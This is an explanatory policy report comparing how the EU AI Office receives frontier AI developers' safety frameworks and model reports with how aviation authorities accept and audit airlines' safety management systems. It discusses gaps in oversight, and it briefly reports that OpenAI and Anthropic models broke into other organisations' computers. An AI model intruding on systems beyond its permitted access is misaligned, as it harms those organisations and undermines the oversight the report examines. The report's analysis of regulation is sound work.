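# How the EU AI Office reviews frontier developers' safety frameworks, compared with how aviation authorities accept and supervise safety management systems

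## The two regimes: aviation safety management and the EU rules for the most capable AI models

EU law now requires both airlines and the developers of the most capable AI models to find and control the dangers of their own activities, and public authorities to check that they do. In aviation, the company's system for doing this is called a safety management system (SMS), and authorities have dealt with such systems since the early 2000s. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Safety and Security Framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces the gravest risks of its models. The European Commission's AI Office, which receives these frameworks, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026.

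### What a safety management system is

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's documented and practised way of finding hazards, controlling risks, checking that the controls work and assigning responsibility for safety. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules for these systems. The oldest rules date from November 2001, according to ICAO's *Standards and Recommended Practices*. Since 2013 ICAO has gathered them in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The latest revision, published in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), became applicable on 26 November 2026.

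Annex 19 divides an SMS into four components: safety policy, objectives and resources; safety risk management; safety assurance; and safety promotion. An invented example makes them easier to understand.

Suppose an airline opens a route to an airport in a mountain valley. Under the policy component, its managers have already signed a safety policy, named one executive who answers for safety, and promised not to penalize pilots who report honest mistakes. A few weeks after the first flight, several pilots report that they came in too fast, and the flight data confirm it. The airline handles the problem through risk management. Its safety staff trace the fast approaches to late descent clearances combined with an afternoon tailwind, then estimate how likely an aircraft is to run off the end of the runway and how bad that would be. The airline then bans landings there above a certain tailwind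 and adds the approach to its simulator training.

The next step is assurance. For six months the staff count fast approaches per thousand landings, and if the rate does not fall, they look for what they missed. For promotion, the airline trains its crews and tells them what it changed and why, so that the next pilot who notices something odd will report it.

In Annex 19, ICAO defines safety as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level", and risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's consequences. An SMS therefore does not guarantee zero accidents, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Annex 19 also leaves responsibility for safety with the company, even after an authority approves its SMS.

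Deciding what is acceptable has proved hard even in aviation. Until November 2026, Annex 19 required each state to set an "acceptable level of safety performance" for its aviation as a whole. ICAO dropped the requirement because states had trouble meeting it. States must now choose indicators to measure their safety performance, and set targets where that makes sense.

### Who does what in aviation

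ICAO does not certify or inspect airlines. Its standards bind states, and only with what ICAO calls "conditional binding force": a state that departs from a standard must notify the organisation of the difference. Under Annex 19, states must require an SMS from several kinds of organisation:

- airlines and helicopter operators that fly internationally for hire
- training organisations whose work exposes them to the risks of flight
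- maintenance organisations that serve international operators
- designers and manufacturers of aircraft, engines and propellers
- air traffic services
- certified airports

The latest amendment added certified heliports, operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights, and the maintenance organisations that serve those operators.

Each state must also manage safety across its aviation sector through a State Safety Programme (SSP), a set of laws, activities and safety goals. The programme is based on eight "critical elements" of oversight, including basic legislation, qualified staff and resolving safety issues.

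Each airline is supervised by a competent authority. In the EU this is usually a national body, such as the Irish Aviation Authority for an airline based in Ireland. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prepares the common rules, certifies aircraft designs, inspects the work of the national authorities, and supervises some operators directly. In the United States a single agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes the rules and certifies and inspects aircraft and airlines. In both systems, the authority first judges whether the airline's safety management system (SMS) meets the requirements. This step is called acceptance. The authority then carries out surveillance, which consists of planned audits, inspections and monitoring, for as long as the airline holds its certificate.

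### Which AI models and companies the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals mostly with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which such products run. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are models so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model is presumed to belong in this category once the total computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

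The threshold is a precise number, but how many companies it covers is less certain. In a July 2025 statement, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. The statement accompanies the code's text in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation. The experts also warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

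A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model and wherever it has its headquarters, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act therefore covers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Mistral AI in Paris. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but companies that sign the safety code commit to assessing risks during development too.

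The supervisory structure is simpler for general-purpose AI models than for aviation. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, and the Act's references to the office mean the Commission. The Commission has exclusive competence over these models, so a provider has one supervisor for the whole EU, with no national authority in between.

Article 55 puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion and theft.

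### The Framework and the Model Report

The Framework and the Model Report come from the Code of Practice of July 2025, and Article 55 mentions neither. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are open to every provider of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few providers with systemic-risk models.

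The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for its purpose, but codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act last summer. A signatory that follows the Code has a recognised way of arguing that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still disagree. By contrast, the law requires airlines to have an SMS.

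The Framework applies to the company as a whole. In it a signatory describes how it assesses systemic risks, how it decides whether they are acceptable and how it reduces them. Four risks are compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each of these, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model gives substantial help to someone without training. The signatory then sets out which safeguards each tier requires and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It also explains who inside the company is responsible for what, and whether anyone outside it, including governments,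 has a say in the decision to go ahead with a model.

A Model Report usually covers a single model and amounts to the company's case for releasing it. The core is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, with the safety margins the company has allowed and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. Around that core the signatory has to supply a good deal of evidence, as the text published by the Future of Life Institute shows:

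- a description of the model and of how the company intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions under which it runs)
- the results of all evaluations that bear on systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each
- the safeguards in place and their known limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
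- an outline of how the company means to develop the model over the next six months

The signatory must also tell the AI Office about developments that change the overall risk. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Much of this resembles an airline's SMS. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is almost ICAO's definition. Identifying, analysing and reducing systemic risks corresponds to safety risk management. Monitoring after release, reporting incidents and reviewing the Framework at least once a year correspond to safety assurance. The Code also calls for clear responsibilities from the board down to the operational teams, which would fall under safety policy in an SMS, and for a "healthy risk culture", which would fall under safety promotion.

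The question of what is acceptable also arises under the Code, and more sharply. Each signatory writes its own acceptance criteria and decides whether a model meets them. It must justify the criteria and the decision to the AI Office, but the Code sets no common risk limit for all providers.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others are IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. Many of these are small firms for which only the transparency and copyright chapters are likely to matter.

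Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

A provider that has not signed the Code but has a systemic-risk model on the EU market still has the same four duties under Article 55, and must find another adequate way to show that it fulfils them. It does not have to produce a Framework or a Model Report in the Code's form, so the AI Office lacks the standard set of documents that it can expect from OpenAI or Google.

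### When the duties and powers began

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the stages in which the rules for general-purpose models take effect. Every model released since 2 August 2025 has had to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules, to give providers time to work with the AI Office. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

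That last date matters less than it once did. When the Code came out, its drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as typical of the models it covered. All three predate August 2025, so they have the longer deadline, but it does not apply to the models that have since surpassed them.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems are a separate category that includes certain recruitment tools and medical devices. But the European Union restated 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and none of the Omnibus's recitals announces a delay for general-purpose models. The enforcement powers took effect on schedule, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported the following day.

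The Omnibus also spelled out the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. These are separate from the AI Office's powers over the models themselves.

### Limits of the comparison

Aviation practice carries over to AI only in part. Aviation authorities certify many airlines and can compare them, whereas the AI Office oversees a handful of providers whose methods differ and keep changing. Airlines and their regulators learn from decades of accident and incident records, while AI providers have few disasters to study and must rely largely on tests and imagined scenarios. An airline's SMS governs the use of aircraft whose design an authority has already certified, but a provider's Framework covers models that no authority has to approve before their release in the EU.

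## Accepting a safety management system and receiving a safety framework

An EU airline may not carry paying passengers until its competent authority has examined its SMS and issued a certificate. A company that has signed the Code of Practice also has to submit its safety documents to the AI Office around the time it releases a model, but it does not have to wait for a response.

### How an EU airline gets its certificate

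The EU's air operations rules have matching parts for airlines, with numbers beginning with ORO, and for authorities, with numbers beginning with ARO. ORO.GEN.200 requires every airline to run a management system. The SMS is the larger part of it, and the rest is mainly a function that monitors the airline's own compliance with the rules. An executive called the accountable manager answers for the whole system. The system must match the airline's size and the complexity of its flying, so an airline with three turboprops can have a less extensive system than Lufthansa's.

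Suppose a company plans to fly regional jets out of Dublin. Under EASA's guidance, it should apply to the Irish Aviation Authority at least 90 days before its first planned flight. The inspectors first review the operations manual, which sets out how the airline conducts its flights, and the documents that describe its management system. According to EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2023), a guide for inspectors, they can do much of this first assessment at their desks. When they visit the airline, they can also ask the accountable manager what the system is for, and ask mechanics or cabin crew how they would report a problem.

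The authority also uses the visit to check that the company works as its manuals describe. Inspectors audit the facilities, and the airline flies one or more demonstration flights as if they were ordinary commercial services.

The inspectors may well find gaps, such as a manual that doesn't say who is allowed to accept a high risk. The authority then tells the company in writing what to correct. Once the company has closed these findings and satisfied the authority that it complies with the rules, the authority issues the certificate under ARO.GEN.310. The certificate has no expiry date, and its attached terms specify what kinds of flying it covers. The authority accepts the SMS by certifying the airline, rather than by issuing a separate certificate, and from then on audits the SMS at intervals.

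### Present, suitable, operating, effective

Inspectors need some way to tell a working SMS from a well-written one. EASA's guide has them grade each process on four levels:

- **Present:** the organisation has documented the process.
- **Suitable:** the process fits the organisation's size and complexity and the risks of its work.
- **Operating:** staff use the process, and it produces an output.
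- **Effective:** the process achieves what it should and makes operations safer.

One example is the system for reporting safety problems, such as the fast approaches at the mountain airport. It is present if the airline's documents describe a confidential channel and a database, name the people who handle reports and give them deadlines, all of which an inspector can check by reading a manual.

A reporting system is suitable if staff can reach it easily and if contractors and suppliers can report problems too. A small operator may need only a secured box on the wall, and a large one an app. To grade the system as operating, the inspector needs evidence that reports come in, that trained investigators work out what happened and why, and that the airline tells the person who reported the problem what it did about it.

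A system gets the highest grade, effective, when people have enough trust to report their own mistakes and managers change their decisions because of the reports. At the mountain airport, the evidence would be the tailwind limit that followed the pilots' reports and a later fall in the rate of fast approaches.

EASA applies the same scale to risk assessment, where the parallel with AI is closest. For this process to be suitable, the airline needs usable definitions of severity and likelihood, a way to use expert judgement where data are missing, and a clear rule on who may accept which level of risk. Inspectors also check that the airline has defined how much risk it is willing to accept. The airline sets these criteria itself, and the authority reviews them before the first flight.

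A new airline cannot show that its SMS is operating because it has not started flying, so at entry EASA requires only that every process be present and suitable. If any is not, the authority should refuse approval. During the first surveillance cycle, the processes should also be operating, and the inspector raises a finding against any that is not. If a process is operating but not effective, the inspector usually makes only an observation, which is a suggestion for improvement. The inspector raises a finding instead if the airline has repeatedly ignored signs that the system is not working.

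SM ICG's *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019), from an international group of aviation authorities, uses the same four-grade scale, partly so that one authority can accept an SMS that another has assessed. EASA also uses the grades to set a minimum standard for companies that design aircraft. Bosso, Grama and Boersma (2024) told these companies in *2024 SMS Workshop* that by 7 March 2025 they would need every element of the SMS to be present and suitable, and at least a minimum set of elements to be operating.

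On the web page for its *Management System Assessment Tool*, EASA says the guide is not legally binding and warns against using it as a checklist, since a compliant organisation is not necessarily safe. An inspector who checks every line can push a company into an overcomplicated SMS and still overlook a major risk. EASA is also wary of turning the grades into scores, because companies may start working to raise their scores.

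### Operators that only send a declaration

In the EU, some operators send the authority a declaration that they comply with the rules instead of getting certified. They include companies that fly their own managers in a business jet and most firms that do aerial photography for customers. These operators need a management system under ORO.GEN.200, just as airlines do, but no inspector has to accept it before they start flying.

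Under ARO.GEN.345, the authority checks that a declaration contains the required information and acknowledges receipt. If information is missing or the declaration indicates a breach of the rules, the authority must raise this with the operator and, where necessary, inspect the operator. According to EASA's guidance, checking a declaration does not imply an inspection.

The United States has recently taken a similar step. The FAA's SMS rules, in Part 5 of its regulations, used to bind only the large scheduled and charter airlines, but a 2024 revision extended them to smaller charter operators, air-tour companies and certain manufacturers. Existing charter and tour operators have until 28 May 2027 to set up an SMS and send the FAA a declaration of compliance. FAA inspectors then look at the SMS during their normal oversight. These operators already hold an FAA certificate or authorisation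 to fly, so the declaration covers only their SMS.

### What an AI provider submits, and when

For an AI provider, the process starts when it learns that a model has passed or will pass the AI Act's computation threshold. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so many will know before training begins that a model will pass the threshold.

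When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the strict category. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider that disputes such a designation must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons. This classification is the only formal decision the Commission takes about a model at entry. It determines which duties apply to the model, but not whether the provider's safeguards are good enough.

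Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification and at least two weeks before release. The company does the confirming itself. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework. Under Measure 7.7, the Model Report is due by the time of release.

The table follows a hypothetical company that has just signed the Code and uses all the time it is allowed. The dates do not account for public holidays.

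| Date | What the company does | Rule behind the date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2027 | Notifies the Commission of its model | Within two weeks of knowing that the model passes the threshold |
| 31 May | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release |
| 7 June | Gives the AI Office access to the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 14 June | Releases the model and submits the full Model Report, or an interim one if it may delay | By the time of release |
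| 5 July | Submits the full Model Report, if it delayed | 15 business days after release |

The AI Office therefore receives the Framework one week before the model's public release, but it can receive the Model Report as late as that day. An established signatory will usually have a Framework already, and the AI Office may have known it for months, but this does not give the Office earlier access to the evidence about the new model.

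The company may wait until 5 July only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. Under Measures 7.2 and 7.5, the interim report need only contain the company's case for release, an account of how it decided to go ahead, and any developments that change the wider risk picture.

The company can leave the test results, the samples of the model's output and the description of its safeguards until the full report. For three weeks, the AI Office could have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it, while people are already using the model.

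### Closest to a declaration

The EU declaration is the aviation entry procedure closest to the AI Office's receipt of a safety framework. The company vouches for itself, the authority receives the document, and the activity can begin. The AI Office receives a much longer document than an aviation authority gets from the owner of a business jet, whose declaration is a short form. But ARO.GEN.345 requires the aviation authority to check and acknowledge the form, while neither the Code nor Article 55 of the AI Act puts a similar duty on the AI Office.

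The two regimes also apply their lighter entry requirements to very different cases. In the EU, airlines that sell tickets to the public need a certificate, while operators that expose fewer people to risk can submit a declaration. Under the AI Act, the AI Office only has to receive the safety frameworks for models in the Act's most demanding category. The FAA's declarations are no closer a match, because the operators that submit them already hold a certificate and AI providers do not.

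EASA's four grades show how receiving a Framework differs from accepting a safety management system. A Framework is, in the Code's words, a "high-level description" of processes, some of them only planned. The AI Office can tell as soon as a Framework arrives whether the required parts are present. Judging whether they are suitable requires checking whether the company's risk tiers and safeguards fit the models it is building. An inspector has to make that judgment before an airline's first flight, but nobody at the AI Office has to make it before a model's release. The Model Report could show that the processes are operating, since it contains their results, but it may come too late to affect the decision to release.

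### What receipt means in law

A company's legal position does not change when the AI Office receives its Framework. The signatory still decides whether to release a model, according to Measure 4.2 in the text published by the Future of Life Institute. If the signatory finds the systemic risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

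Neither the Code nor Article 55 gives the AI Office a deadline for objecting, and neither treats silence as consent. A provider that hears nothing for a year can still face an investigation over its Framework. It would struggle to argue that it had relied on the silence, because EU courts protect such reliance only where an authority has given precise assurances.

Under the Code's stated objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Signatories do gain narrower enforcement, since the Commission will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025).

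A harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard written at the Commission's request, would give providers more than a code of practice does. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* text, a provider that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Providers may rely on a code of practice only until a harmonised standard is published.

The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code, not any company's Framework, so the official endorsement does not clear the companies that signed the Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported that the Commission published its opinion on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code came out, and found that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board made a separate assessment. Under Article 56, in the version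 published by the Future of Life Institute, both had to judge whether the Code covers the duties in the Act. The endorsement was not final, since the Commission kept the Code open to monitoring and adaptation, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Aviation regulators make two separate judgements, one on the method and one on the company. EASA publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which are non-binding methods that it considers good enough to satisfy a given rule. An airline that adopts these methods must still convince its own authority that it follows them before it gets a certificate. The endorsement of the Code corresponds to EASA's judgement on the method, but the AI regime has no equivalent, at entry, to the authority's judgement on the individual company.

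Until its enforcement powers began, the European Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

### Complying by other means

Both regimes let a company depart from the recommended method. They differ over who has to agree, and when.

Under EASA's acceptable means of compliance, a larger airline should have a safety review board chaired by the accountable manager. If an airline wants to give the board's job to a different body, ORO.GEN.120 requires it to first send its authority a full description of the arrangement, including any changes to its manuals, and an assessment showing that it still meets the underlying rule. The airline may make the switch only after the authority approves.

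The authority also informs the other member states of an approval of this kind. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ARO* (2014) specifies that the notice should identify the standard method and the rule concerned. A second airline that wants to do the same must have its own authority process the idea again.

Article 55(2) is much looser. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The paragraph sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require approval before release. For example, a developer outside the Code might prefer to estimate the expected harm from each model rather than use the Code's capability tiers. It would have to show that this method is adequate, but it could release the model before the Commission finished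 its assessment. Here too the AI regime resembles aviation's rule for declared operators, which must notify their alternative methods but do not need prior approval for them.

The European Commission says in the FAQ that non-signatories must report the measures they have taken and explain why these satisfy the Act. It suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's one by one. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they work. Staying outside the Code does not, however, add any waiting time.

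Signatories to the Code may also replace its listed security measures against theft and intrusion with others that achieve the same objectives. They have to justify any replacement in their Model Report, which the AI Office may first see on the day of release.

### Should the AI Office have to approve a Framework?

The most practical argument for the present arrangement is speed. Leading developers release models every few months, and reviewing each one could make European users wait for products that are on sale elsewhere. In the Code's first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with signatories so that models could keep reaching the EU market without delays. The Code allows late Model Reports for much the same reason.

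Speed is a better argument against approving each model than against approving Frameworks, because a Framework changes less often than the models it covers. If the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 providers is right, the AI Office would have few Frameworks to examine, and a fixed deadline for objections would limit the wait. Earlier submission would also give the AI Office some time to review a Framework without delaying the model. In the example above, the company confirms its Framework on 31 May but does not have to submit it until 7 June. If it had to submit it on 31 May, the AI Office would have two weeks to read it before release.

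Another worry is that approval would imply that the model is safe. If the AI Office approved a Framework and the company's model then helped someone build a weapon, the company would point to the approval, and the AI Office might defend its earlier judgement when it ought to revise it. If the AI Office only receives the Framework, nobody can say that the EU declared the model safe.

Aviation authorities have long faced this problem. They accept SMSs, but the airlines remain responsible for safety. Acceptance at entry also means only that the processes exist and suit the company, and does not guarantee that no aircraft will crash. Receiving a framework without accepting it does not avoid the problem altogether. A company can truthfully say that the AI Office has had its Framework for a year and has not objected, and many people will take that as approval.

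The hardest objection to answer is that the science is too unsettled for the AI Office to approve safety frameworks. The Code's recitals describe the search for the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". Without a long accident record like aviation's, the AI Office would have to decide whether a safety margin is wide enough when experts do not agree on how to measure one. An early approval could also tie companies to methods that soon look poor.

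If the science is too immature for the AI Office to judge a Framework, it is also too immature for the company to be sure of its own judgement. The Code still requires the company to make one, and its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. An aviation inspector who grades an SMS before the first flight checks whether the company has usable criteria, has given the decision to the right people and has a sound method for cases where data are missing. The inspector does not try to predict the accident rate. The AI Office could check a Framework in the same way today.

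The answers would still leave much unknown. A company with excellent criteria can apply them to misleading test results, for example because its evaluators failed to draw out everything the model can do. Under the Code, signatories should allow for this in their safety margins. A review of the Framework would show whether a company has a plan for the problem, but only evidence about the particular model could show whether the plan worked.

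## Supervision after acceptance: audits, inspections and information requests

An SMS can get worse after an authority accepts it, for example if experienced safety staff leave, the airline doubles its fleet, or pilots' reports go unread. EU law therefore requires the authority to keep checking an airline for as long as the airline holds its certificate, normally on a cycle of no more than two years. The AI Act sets no such cycle for the companies that the AI Office supervises. The Office collects information from several sources and decides when to look more closely. It first used its power to demand answers in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

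### The two-year cycle

The rules on surveillance are in ARO.GEN.300 and ARO.GEN.305 of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), which EASA republishes with its amendments in *Easy Access Rules for Air Operations* (2026). The authority must use audits and inspections, some of them unannounced, to verify that an airline still meets the requirements. Broadly, an audit examines a whole process, such as pilot training, while an inspection looks at a particular aircraft, flight or workshop.

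The authority draws up an oversight programme for each airline. Every cycle must include audits, inspections, and meetings with the accountable manager to keep both sides informed of significant issues. The authority must also record when each audit, inspection and meeting is due and when it takes place.

In a first cycle at the regional-jet airline in Dublin, inspectors from the Irish Aviation Authority might spend several days following a sample of safety reports, each from the pilot who wrote it to the manager who acted on it. One inspector might ride in the cockpit on a scheduled flight, and two others might visit the hangar unannounced during a night shift. At the meeting with the accountable manager, the authority might ask why a third of the airline's captains left within a year.

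The length of the cycle depends on how well the airline has managed safety so far:

| Maximum cycle | When the authority may use it |
|---|---|
| Less than 24 months | There is evidence that the airline's safety performance has declined |
| 24 months | The normal case |
| 36 months | Over the previous 24 months the airline has identified hazards and managed risks effectively, kept full control over changes, received no finding of the most serious grade, and corrected every other finding on time |
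| 48 months | The airline meets all the conditions for 36 months and also reports continuously to the authority on its safety and compliance, through a system that the authority has approved |

The cycle limits how long an authority can go without checking an airline, and risk determines how much the inspectors do in that time. When planning, the authority has to consider the complexity of the airline's operations, the results of earlier audits and the risks. An airline that flies into mountain airports at night can expect closer supervision than one that flies the same aircraft between large airports in flat country, even if both are on a 24-month cycle.

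Operators that only send a declaration, such as the owner of a business jet, also come under an oversight programme. The authority plans their audits and inspections according to risk, including unannounced ones where appropriate, but the 24-month limit does not apply.

### What ramp inspections measure

In a ramp inspection, an inspector boards a parked aircraft between flights and checks its condition, documents, crew licences and cargo. European inspectors mostly check aircraft from operators that another country supervises, so Greek officials might inspect the Dublin airline's aircraft in Athens. This gives the airline's own authority a second opinion from people who have no working relationship with the airline.

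Inspectors from 48 states carried out 10,683 of these inspections in 2025 and raised 9,844 findings, according to EASA's *2025 output of the EU RAMP Inspection Programme* (2026). They visited 6,804 aircraft belonging to 1,229 operators and checked about 44 items each time. Just under half of the findings were in the mildest category, and about a fifth, or 2,042, were in the most serious. (EASA's breakdown by inspection item adds up to 10,099 findings, slightly more than its headline total.)

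On commercial flights, inspectors most often found loose or missing fasteners with only a minor influence on safety, recording 698 cases. The serious findings included 123 cases of improperly secured cargo and 146 cases of required maintenance that was skipped or not done according to instructions.

The inspections averaged 0.92 findings each, but fewer than 92% of aircraft may have had a problem, because one neglected aircraft can produce six findings and the next five none. Authorities also give priority to operators that worry them instead of choosing aircraft at random, so the average can't be used to estimate the condition of all aircraft in Europe. If it rose next year, the cause could be worse maintenance, better targeting or stricter inspectors.

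Ramp inspections also reveal little about an SMS. An inspector who has less than an hour beside an aircraft can't see how the airline weighs risks or what its managers do with reports.

Some findings are a clue to whether an operator's staff detect and report defects. Inspectors found 604 cases in which an aircraft had a significant defect and there was no evidence that the operator had identified or was monitoring it. In another 221 cases, someone knew of a defect but had not reported or assessed it. One such case may be an individual lapse, but ten at the same airline would suggest that people there have stopped reporting problems. The authority that oversees the airline should find out why at the next audit.

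### When supervision of an SMS became too thin

Auditing an SMS can save an authority a lot of work, because a company that finds its own faults needs less outside inspection. The danger is that inspectors stop checking aircraft and crews before they know that the SMS works. Government auditors in Canada and the United States have each documented a case in which an authority supervised safety management poorly.

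Canada was among the first countries to require an SMS, starting with its large airlines in 2005. Transport Canada, the federal department that writes and enforces the aviation rules, then shifted much of its inspectors' work from direct checks to assessing companies' systems. *Oversight of Civil Aviation* (2012), an audit by the Auditor General of Canada, found that inspectors had completed only 67% of the inspections planned for the 2010–11 financial year, even though the plan covered only the companies and activities that the department considered higher-risk.

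Most of the inspections that Transport Canada did carry out failed to follow its own method in full, and managers barely reviewed them. The information it used to identify risky companies was sometimes missing or out of date. It also had no plan for how many inspectors and engineers it needed. The department agreed with all of the Auditor General's recommendations.

The American case concerned what inspectors accepted more than inspections they missed. In 2018, a hotline complaint and an engine failure that killed a passenger prompted the US Transportation Department's independent Inspector General to begin an audit of how the FAA supervised Southwest Airlines. The FAA's supervision of the same airline had already caused a scandal in 2008.

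*FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) reported that Southwest bought 88 used aircraft from foreign airlines between 2013 and 2017 and put them into service without the required confirmation that they met US standards. The aircraft made more than 150,000 flights, carrying 17.2 million passengers. Southwest also frequently gave its pilots wrong figures for aircraft weight and balance, which pilots need to know to take off safely. The FAA let the airline keep flying the used aircraft because it accepted Southwest's own judgement that the risks were low.

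When FAA inspectors reviewed Southwest's SMS, they did not evaluate the airline's risk assessments or safety culture, because the agency had given them no guidance on how to do so. On EASA's four-grade scale, they could have graded the airline's process for assessing risk as present, but they had little basis for grading it as effective. The FAA agreed with all 11 of the Inspector General's recommendations, while Southwest rejected the criticism of its safety culture.

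The AI Office could make the same mistake as the FAA if it checks that a Model Report is complete but does not test the company's reasoning.

### How information reaches the AI Office

Article 89 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to take the actions it needs to monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories keep to the Code. It sets no minimum frequency and does not require a plan for each provider. The AI Office can start asking questions on its own initiative, but it also depends on what other people send it:

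| What the AI Office receives | Who sends it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Mainly companies that build products on a provider's model | When they suspect a breach of the Act |
| Whistleblower reports | Employees and others who work with a provider | When they decide to speak up |
| Alerts | The scientific panel | When it suspects a systemic risk |
| Serious-incident reports | The provider | Under the Code, within 2 to 15 days of learning of the incident, depending on the harm |
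| Updated Model Reports | Signatories | At least every six months for their most capable models, with exceptions |

Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has set up separate online channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that use a provider's model in their own products. Whistleblowers may be the most useful of these sources, because an engineer at the provider may know that it cut a round of testing short, whereas a company that builds an app on the model sees only how the model behaves.

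The scientific panel consists of independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. They took up their posts in June 2026. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category.

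*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must name a contact at the provider and state the facts and reasons for concern. The Commission may then request information, evaluate the model, ask for measures to reduce the risk, or decide that none of these steps is necessary. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider.

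Only the Model Reports arrive on a roughly regular schedule. Under the Code, signatories should update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, but a company can skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month from release, or if the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. The AI Office has no obligation to respond to an update or check it.

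An aviation authority can extend the gap between an airline's audits to up to four years if the airline reports continuously on its own safety. The airline must first have good results from at least two years of ordinary audits and inspections, and the authority must approve its reporting system. Signatories to the Code report on themselves from the start, before the AI Office has had a comparable chance to learn whether their reports are reliable.

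Several advocacy groups see this as a weakness. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about how much computation a company used or how a model performed in tests.

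### The incidents of summer 2026

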